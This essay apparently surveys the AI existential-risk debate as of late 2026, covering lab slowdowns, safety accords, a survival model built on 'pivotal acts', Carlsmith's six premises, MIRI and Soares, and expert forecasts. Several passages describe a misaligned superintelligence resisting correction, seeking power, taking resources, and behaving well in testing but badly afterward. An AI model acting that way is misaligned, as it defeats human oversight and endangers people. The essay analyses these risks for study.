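OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model in early September to strengthen its safeguards, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). The delay can't have been very long, because the company had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November.

The clearest evidence of restraint came on 30 November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main aims were to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that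 no security incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

None of these measures cancelled a model, and each left a good deal of work free to continue:

| Measure | What it doesn't hold back |
|---|---|
| OpenAI launches Astra later | Training, and use of the model inside the company |
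| Anthropic pauses general releases | Training, and use of the models inside the company |
| Anthropic starts pretraining at least six weeks late | Improvements to existing models and research on better methods |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before a new frontier model helps with capabilities research | Capabilities research with older models |

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It looks smaller beside Anthropic's acceleration. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR had estimated earlier in November, from the company's internal data and staff interviews, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. If Anthropic lost six weeks of progress in a year and kept up the doubled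 pace for the other 46, it would still advance about 1.8 times as far as it had in a year at the old pace.

The 14-day wait, which Anthropic calls experimental, adds little delay today but could matter more later. If a new generation of models takes six months to develop, the wait adds only 8% to that time. If AI cut development to two weeks, the wait would double the time, and the company could complete at most 26 generations a year however fast the research became. A fixed delay therefore slows development most when AI is improving itself fastest, provided that the company keeps to it and rivals adopt it too.

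Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Share prices can move for many reasons on a given day, but investors evidently didn't expect a six-week delay to ruin the company. Restraint may cost developers less than they fear, or this delay may have been too short to cost much.

### Outsiders step in, and rivals carry on

Outsiders got involved in 2026, as Critch had expected, although accidents alarmed them more than the deliberate demonstrations he had in mind. In June, according to Parekh, the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. That is strong evidence that a government can stop a leading company quickly when it wants to.

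In September it asked for much less. On the 29th, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed President Trump's White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight: internal controls on each model, a company team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Amodei called it "a start", and his second essay also welcomed a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents.

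On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026).

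Events also fit Yudkowsky's prediction. Meta introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October, a month after Amodei's essay. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month that Anthropic delayed its training. Amodei still regards stopping AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argued that Anthropic makes this worse. The company wants to lead so that others will copy its safety practices, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", but its lead also pushes them to build superintelligence sooner. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field but thinks the influence is worth it. He says other companies quickly take an interest in a safety practice when job candidates cite it as their reason for choosing Anthropic.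 Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them justifies speeding up the field.

In these months, one company postponed a major training run without any law or agreement, which disproves the crude claim that competition makes restraint impossible. It doesn't disprove Yudkowsky's claim, which was about what happens when others don't follow, and so far the others have given him little reason to change his mind.

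### Signs of a real slowdown

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing the frontier" as controlling when AI above a given level of capability first appears in a country or the world. By that definition, Anthropic's delay doesn't pace the frontier if a rival reaches the same level on schedule. In a real slowdown, the rate of improvement would fall at all the leading companies, and evaluators could measure that rate much as METR did at Anthropic.

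Other figures are easier to collect but also easier to misread. Longer gaps between releases might only mean that companies were keeping their best models private and using them to build the next ones, so the useful date is when a company starts using a model internally. It would be significant if the largest training runs stopped growing, but better algorithms would still let companies get more from the same compute.

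Another sign would be an evaluator with the power to stop a release. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf pointed out that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic, and it has published an unflattering estimate of the company's acceleration, but publishing a finding doesn't stop a release. Amodei's second essay proposes a law that would block the training or release of models whose capabilities have outgrown their safeguards. If Congress passed it, the first use of the law to block a valuable model would be much better evidence than another signed declaration.

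An earlier and smaller test comes in January 2027, when Anthropic decides whether its security and alignment have improved enough to begin the training it postponed. If Anthropic publishes the standard it used and lets its evaluators comment, outsiders will be able to judge whether it would have waited longer if it had not met that standard.

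## What the argument adds to the case for existential risk

People who want AI companies to slow down often believe that a misaligned superintelligence would be catastrophic and would probably kill everyone. They also believe that nothing anyone can do in time would reliably stop somebody from building one. The argument about pivotal acts assumes the first claim and supports only the second, since a misaligned superintelligence would be no more dangerous if every proposed act turned out to be hopeless.

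Prevention still greatly reduces the risk. The smallpox virus is as deadly as ever, but it hardly threatens anyone, because vaccination eradicated the disease and two guarded laboratories hold the last known stocks.

### A small model of survival

Suppose that one developer reaches superintelligence ahead of the others. Let *a* be the chance that this leader solves alignment, *s* the chance that it then stops the others from building their own, and *o* the chance that the others are safe if nobody stops them. If a leader that fails at alignment kills everyone, the chance of survival is

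*a*[*s* + (1 − *s*)*o*]

The model is this report's own, and its figures are illustrations, not estimates. With *a* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.2, survival is about 17% if *o* = 0.1 and about 50% if *o* = 0.8. The leader is equally skilled in both cases and equally unlikely to manage a pivotal act. The table keeps *a* at 0.6 and varies the other two:

| Chance that the leader stops the others (*s*) | Survival if *o* = 0.1 | Survival if *o* = 0.5 | Survival if *o* = 0.8 |
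|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 30% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 36% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 45% | 54% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A guaranteed way to stop the others raises the chance of survival from 6% to 60% if they are very likely to fail, but by only 12 percentage points if they will probably be safe anyway. Someone who believes that *o* is tiny will therefore care about little except *s* and *a*, which is roughly Yudkowsky's position.

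The value of *o* also affects whether attempting a pivotal act is wise. Critch feared that planning one would provoke a race. Suppose such a plan doubles *s* from 0.2 to 0.4, but the hurry cuts *a* from 0.6 to 0.5. The chance of survival rises from 17% to 23% if *o* = 0.1, but falls from 50% to 44% if *o* = 0.8. Two people who agree on how much harm the plan does could therefore disagree about whether to go ahead because they estimate *o* differently.

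So far the model treats the claim about danger as certain. If *d* is the probability that the claim is true, the risk becomes

*d*{1 − *a*[*s* + (1 − *s*)*o*]}

With the original figures and *o* = 0.1, the risk is 83% for someone who is sure of the danger and about 8% for someone who gives it a probability of 10%. Pessimism about pivotal acts can increase the part in curly brackets, but it cannot raise the risk above *d*.

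The model leaves out misuse and war. It also covers only worlds in which somebody builds a superintelligence, so it excludes a lasting international halt.

### What would make the other developers safe

A high value of *o* is hard to reach, because one failure among the others may be enough to kill everyone. Suppose there are five of them, Yudkowsky's figure for two years after the leader, and each has the same 60% chance as the leader of solving alignment. If their chances are independent, the chance that all five succeed is about 8%. For *o* to reach 80%, each would need a chance of about 96%.

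The chances would not be independent if everyone used the same method. If the leader published an alignment technique that took few resources to use, and the others adopted it, the leader's success would be good evidence that the technique would work for them too.

Slow progress would give methods time to spread and governments time to keep careless developers out. Forecasts of the time available differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to outperform nearly all professionals at non-physical work by 2047, if it does so this century. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. At a February 2026 summit for people who work on existential risk, the median attendee gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI could do more than 90% of the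 jobs in the 2025 economy. The fourteen years between these dates could make a large difference to both *o* and *a*.

Even if some developers failed, strong defences could raise *o* by stopping misaligned systems before they did lasting harm. Regulation could reduce the number of developers allowed to try. Christiano's many contributions also mostly work by raising *o*. He accepts that AI may well disempower humanity permanently, so he evidently doesn't think *o* is close to 1, but he expects that people can raise it without any one of them stopping all the others.

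### MIRI's case and Soares's list

MIRI's *The Problem*, published on LessWrong in August 2025, argues mostly for the claim about danger. It starts by observing that there is no reason for AI progress to stop at human ability. It adds that a system that can complete long and difficult tasks has to keep pursuing its objective despite obstacles, and that present training methods shape an AI's behaviour without reliably giving it the objective its developers intended. A superintelligence with the wrong objective would therefore have reason to resist correction and to take resources that people need to live. MIRI pictures a superintelligence as, at minimum, a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than humans and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week.

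MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments don't respond aggressively in the near future. That figure hardly depends on pivotal acts, because MIRI thinks nobody is close to solving alignment. If *a*, the leader's chance of aligning its AI, is 5%, the chance of survival can't exceed 5% even if the leader is certain to stop everyone else.

Readers on LessWrong objected that the essay moves too quickly from human-level AI to superintelligence by claiming that AI vastly outstrips people as soon as it can do a task at all, or very soon afterwards. A defender of the essay conceded that chess programs took about 40 years to go from human-comparable to far superhuman, and Go programs about eight. If AI stayed near human level for several years, people would have the chance Kulveit described to learn from it. One critic who made this argument still put the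 chance of an AI takeover at about 35%. Another participant answered that slow progress doesn't remove the first critical try, comparing AI to a dragon that takes ten years to mature instead of a day but will still, at some point, be able to burn down the city for the first time.

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, gave a more detailed account of what would have to go right. Some readers had thought he was predicting a strange and specific disaster. He replied that ruin has many routes and survival has few. His conditions fall into three groups:

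- **The state of the world.** A workable strategy for using AI to prevent disaster has to exist, a leading organisation has to know and accept it, and that organisation needs enough time. Governments must not get in the way.
- **Technical alignment.** Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
- **The organisation itself.** Its managers have to distinguish real solutions from false ones under great pressure, and its staff must not leak the technology or split into rival groups.

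Soares put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. He argued that avoiding it requires success in three areas. The state of the world must allow AI to be deployed to good effect, technical alignment must be solved well enough to do so, and the organisation deploying the AI must function well internally. Pivotal acts, or something like them, account for much of the first area, but an organisation with a perfect strategy could still fail in either of the others.

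Soares recognised that he couldn't multiply the chances of meeting each condition, because a civilisation competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the rest. Suppose there are five conditions and a 20% chance that humanity is competent. If it is, it has a 90% chance of meeting each condition, and otherwise it has a 30% chance. The average chance of meeting each condition is then 42%, and multiplying five of those gives 1.3%. But the true chance of meeting all five is about 12%, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that humanity is competent. Soares concluded the same about the chance of success in his own estimate. Evidence that people would handle AGI far better than they handled COVID-19 could change his mind more than anything else.

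### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith built his argument the other way round, from things that would have to go wrong. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), he gave a probability to each of six premises about the world by 2070, assuming in each case that the earlier ones are true:

1. People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help those plans (65%).
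2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in this way and together do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
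6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

The claim about prevention belongs mainly in the fifth premise, which is about whether people can contain a problem that has already done a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith thought they might. That is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, far from the end of human power, and countries have held back from nuclear power and human cloning. But governments still haven't solved climate change, though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

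Taking the most pessimistic view of containing such a system, by setting the fifth premise to 100%, raises Carlsmith's original estimate from 5% to about 13%. Setting the first two premises to 100% instead, as many people might after the progress of recent years, gives about 10%. Making both changes gives about 25%, and much of the remaining doubt is about how hard alignment is. Pessimism about containment would have a larger effect if it also raised the fourth premise, since better prevention could stop dangerous systems from coming into use at all.

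Carlsmith warned that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the overall probability. Six premises at 90% each give only 53%. Soares lists conditions for survival, so the same habit makes survival look less likely as his list grows. Carlsmith also noted that AI could cause a catastrophe without all six of his premises being true, so the product of his probabilities is a lower bound on the total risk by his own estimates.

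*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides Carlsmith's argument into smaller claims, one of which is that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. This matters to the third premise because a system with this knowledge could behave well while its developers were testing it and badly afterward.

### Doubts about the danger itself

Some critics reject the argument at an earlier point. A commenter called titotal complained that Soares treated an early rogue AI's victory over humanity as nearly certain without listing it as a premise. titotal also pointed out that an AI might do things nobody wants without causing extinction.

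Rob Bensinger answered that human scientific ability is an accidental by-product of evolution, so machines designed for science should be able to do far better. He cited the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed some 2,500 years of human play after about three days of training. However, Go has fixed rules, and a program can easily play itself millions of times. Carlsmith wrote that outside a game, a power-seeking AI would need computers, money, factories or willing people, and a way to avoid detection. It would also face defenders with AI systems of their own. An AI that is better than humans at many things might still not be able to get everything it needs.

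Other people might accept that AI will take control but deny that the result would be terrible, perhaps because they expect very intelligent systems to have good values. In his sixth premise, Carlsmith gave only a 5% chance that such a takeover would not be terrible.

The failure to find a pivotal act does not answer any of these critics. Someone who assigns a 2% probability to the claim about danger should put the risk at no more than 2%, even if nothing can stop rival developers.

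### What experts and forecasters estimate

Surveys have asked different people about different events:

| When | Who | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to October 2022 | Experts and superforecasters in a forecasting tournament | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | From about one in a million to 37%, for the middle 90% of answers above zero |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 published AI researchers | Extremely bad outcomes from AI, such as human extinction | Median of about 5% |
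| February 2026 | 59 people at the summit on existential risk | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament, which brought together specialists in several kinds of existential risk and forecasters with a good record on short-term questions. Participants had months to exchange arguments, and their answers still differed by a factor of several hundred thousand, so the range is more informative than any average.

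The surveys don't show a sharp increase, although the 2026 figure looks like one. The summit's organisers had invited people who already worked on these risks, and their question didn't mention AI, so it also covered nuclear war and pandemics. It counted disempowerment as well as extinction. One attendee put the probability of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely.

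That distinction can change a risk estimate a great deal. A researcher who commented on the survey gave AI takeover about a 35% chance within ten years, and mostly agreed with a colleague's guess that a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. Together these imply an extinction risk of about 9%. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used yet another threshold, asking a panel about a catastrophe, caused directly by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Humanity could survive such a catastrophe, and could also permanently lose power without one.

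Individual estimates can be unstable too. One forecaster recently raised their estimate to 17.42%, and attributed most of the increase to a new way of weighing the arguments and only a modest part to new evidence. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports the view that such numbers are a "gut feeling". It also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. Nearly all the estimates, however, concern systems that nobody has built yet.

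### *AGI Ruin* four years later

In 2026 a LessWrong writer reviewed the 43 points of *AGI Ruin* to see how well they had held up. The writer was not an alignment researcher, but read the early responses and asked people who knew the field better. The writer still agreed with most of the points, including that an arbitrarily powerful AI would kill everyone if its makers failed to align it, and that such an AI might behave differently from the weaker systems its makers had tested.

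The points that fared worst are closely connected with the argument for a pivotal act:

- Yudkowsky had written that the world can't simply decide not to build AGI. The reviewer thought governments could prevent it for more than two years if they were serious, because training a leading model now takes so much hardware and so many people. Yudkowsky and Soares's own book also calls for a halt.
- He had argued that useful skills can't be separated from dangerous ones, as with red and blue cars. Companies now spend billions of dollars training particular skills, and the reviewer observed that those skills improve much faster than the rest.
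- He had warned of sudden leaps in capability. Progress had been gradual so far, even though AI was already doing a lot of AI research.
- He had argued that people can't check the work of an AI that is better than they are. The reviewer found that models did far more security research than any person could, but that a person could still understand nearly all of it.

The reviewer was more impressed by Christiano, who had expected companies to train AI on many short tasks and scientists to work closely with it. Yudkowsky's warnings often relied on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful", which made them hard to test against existing systems.

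Commenters disputed much of this, and argued longest about the cars. One participant said that models trained to be better programmers also become better lawyers, and that nobody can push one skill far ahead without improving the others. In his view, companies were making AI good at exactly the wrong things. Another replied that gains from the newer training methods had carried over to other skills less than he had thought they might. They agreed that settling the question would require figures that only the companies have.

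Somebody else pointed out that capability can rise steadily while danger stays near zero and then climbs steeply. Several harmless generations would not show whether the next one could deceive its testers. Others thought the reviewer was too generous to Christiano, who had lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad and had since become less confident that progress would be slow. Yudkowsky has also made at least one testable prediction. In September 2022 he bet against researchers finding, by the end of 2026, a useful pattern inside a language model that the science of 2006 would not have recognised.

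The review mostly concerns *a*, *s* and *o*. If governments can impose a halt, and if people can learn from gradually improving systems and check their work, alignment is more likely to succeed and more can be done about careless developers. None of this shows that a misaligned superintelligence would be harmless. The past four years have therefore weakened the claim about prevention more than the claim about danger, though systems weaker than a superintelligence could hardly have tested the claim about danger.

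### Whether no known plan means no plan

Yudkowsky's first reason for thinking that no weak pivotal act exists was that people had looked and nobody had named one. How much this proves depends on how likely they were to find one. If *p* is the initial probability that a good plan exists, and *q* is the chance that the search would have found it by now, the probability after a fruitless search is

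*p*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *pq*)

If there is an even chance that something exists, and a search that would have a 90% chance of finding it fails, the probability that it exists falls to 9%. If the search would have only a 20% chance of finding it, the probability falls to 44%, so the failure changes little.

The search seems to have been closer to the second kind, for several reasons. Few people had taken part by 2022. They were mostly looking for a single decisive act, so they could have overlooked a combination of smaller measures. A plan might also depend on AI systems or political alarm that didn't exist yet. And people don't always publish what they find. Yudkowsky, for example, declined to name the act he preferred.

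One reply to this optimism is that if survival is a narrow target, the plans nobody has thought of will mostly be bad ones. MIRI warns against reasoning that good outcomes are as likely as bad ones simply because nobody knows the details, since most lottery tickets lose. One alignment researcher compared the problem to designing a rocket, where a factor the engineers have overlooked is much more likely to blow it up than to save fuel. But the comparison assumes that the target is narrow, and much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano is about whether it is.

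A plan must also be found before the disaster to be of any use, which is why Soares required a leading organisation to know of one and accept it. If nobody finds a way to stop the other developers, *s* is zero and the chance of survival is *a* × *o*. With *a* = 0.6, that ranges from 6% to 48% over the values of *o* in the table, depending on how safe the other developers are without being stopped.
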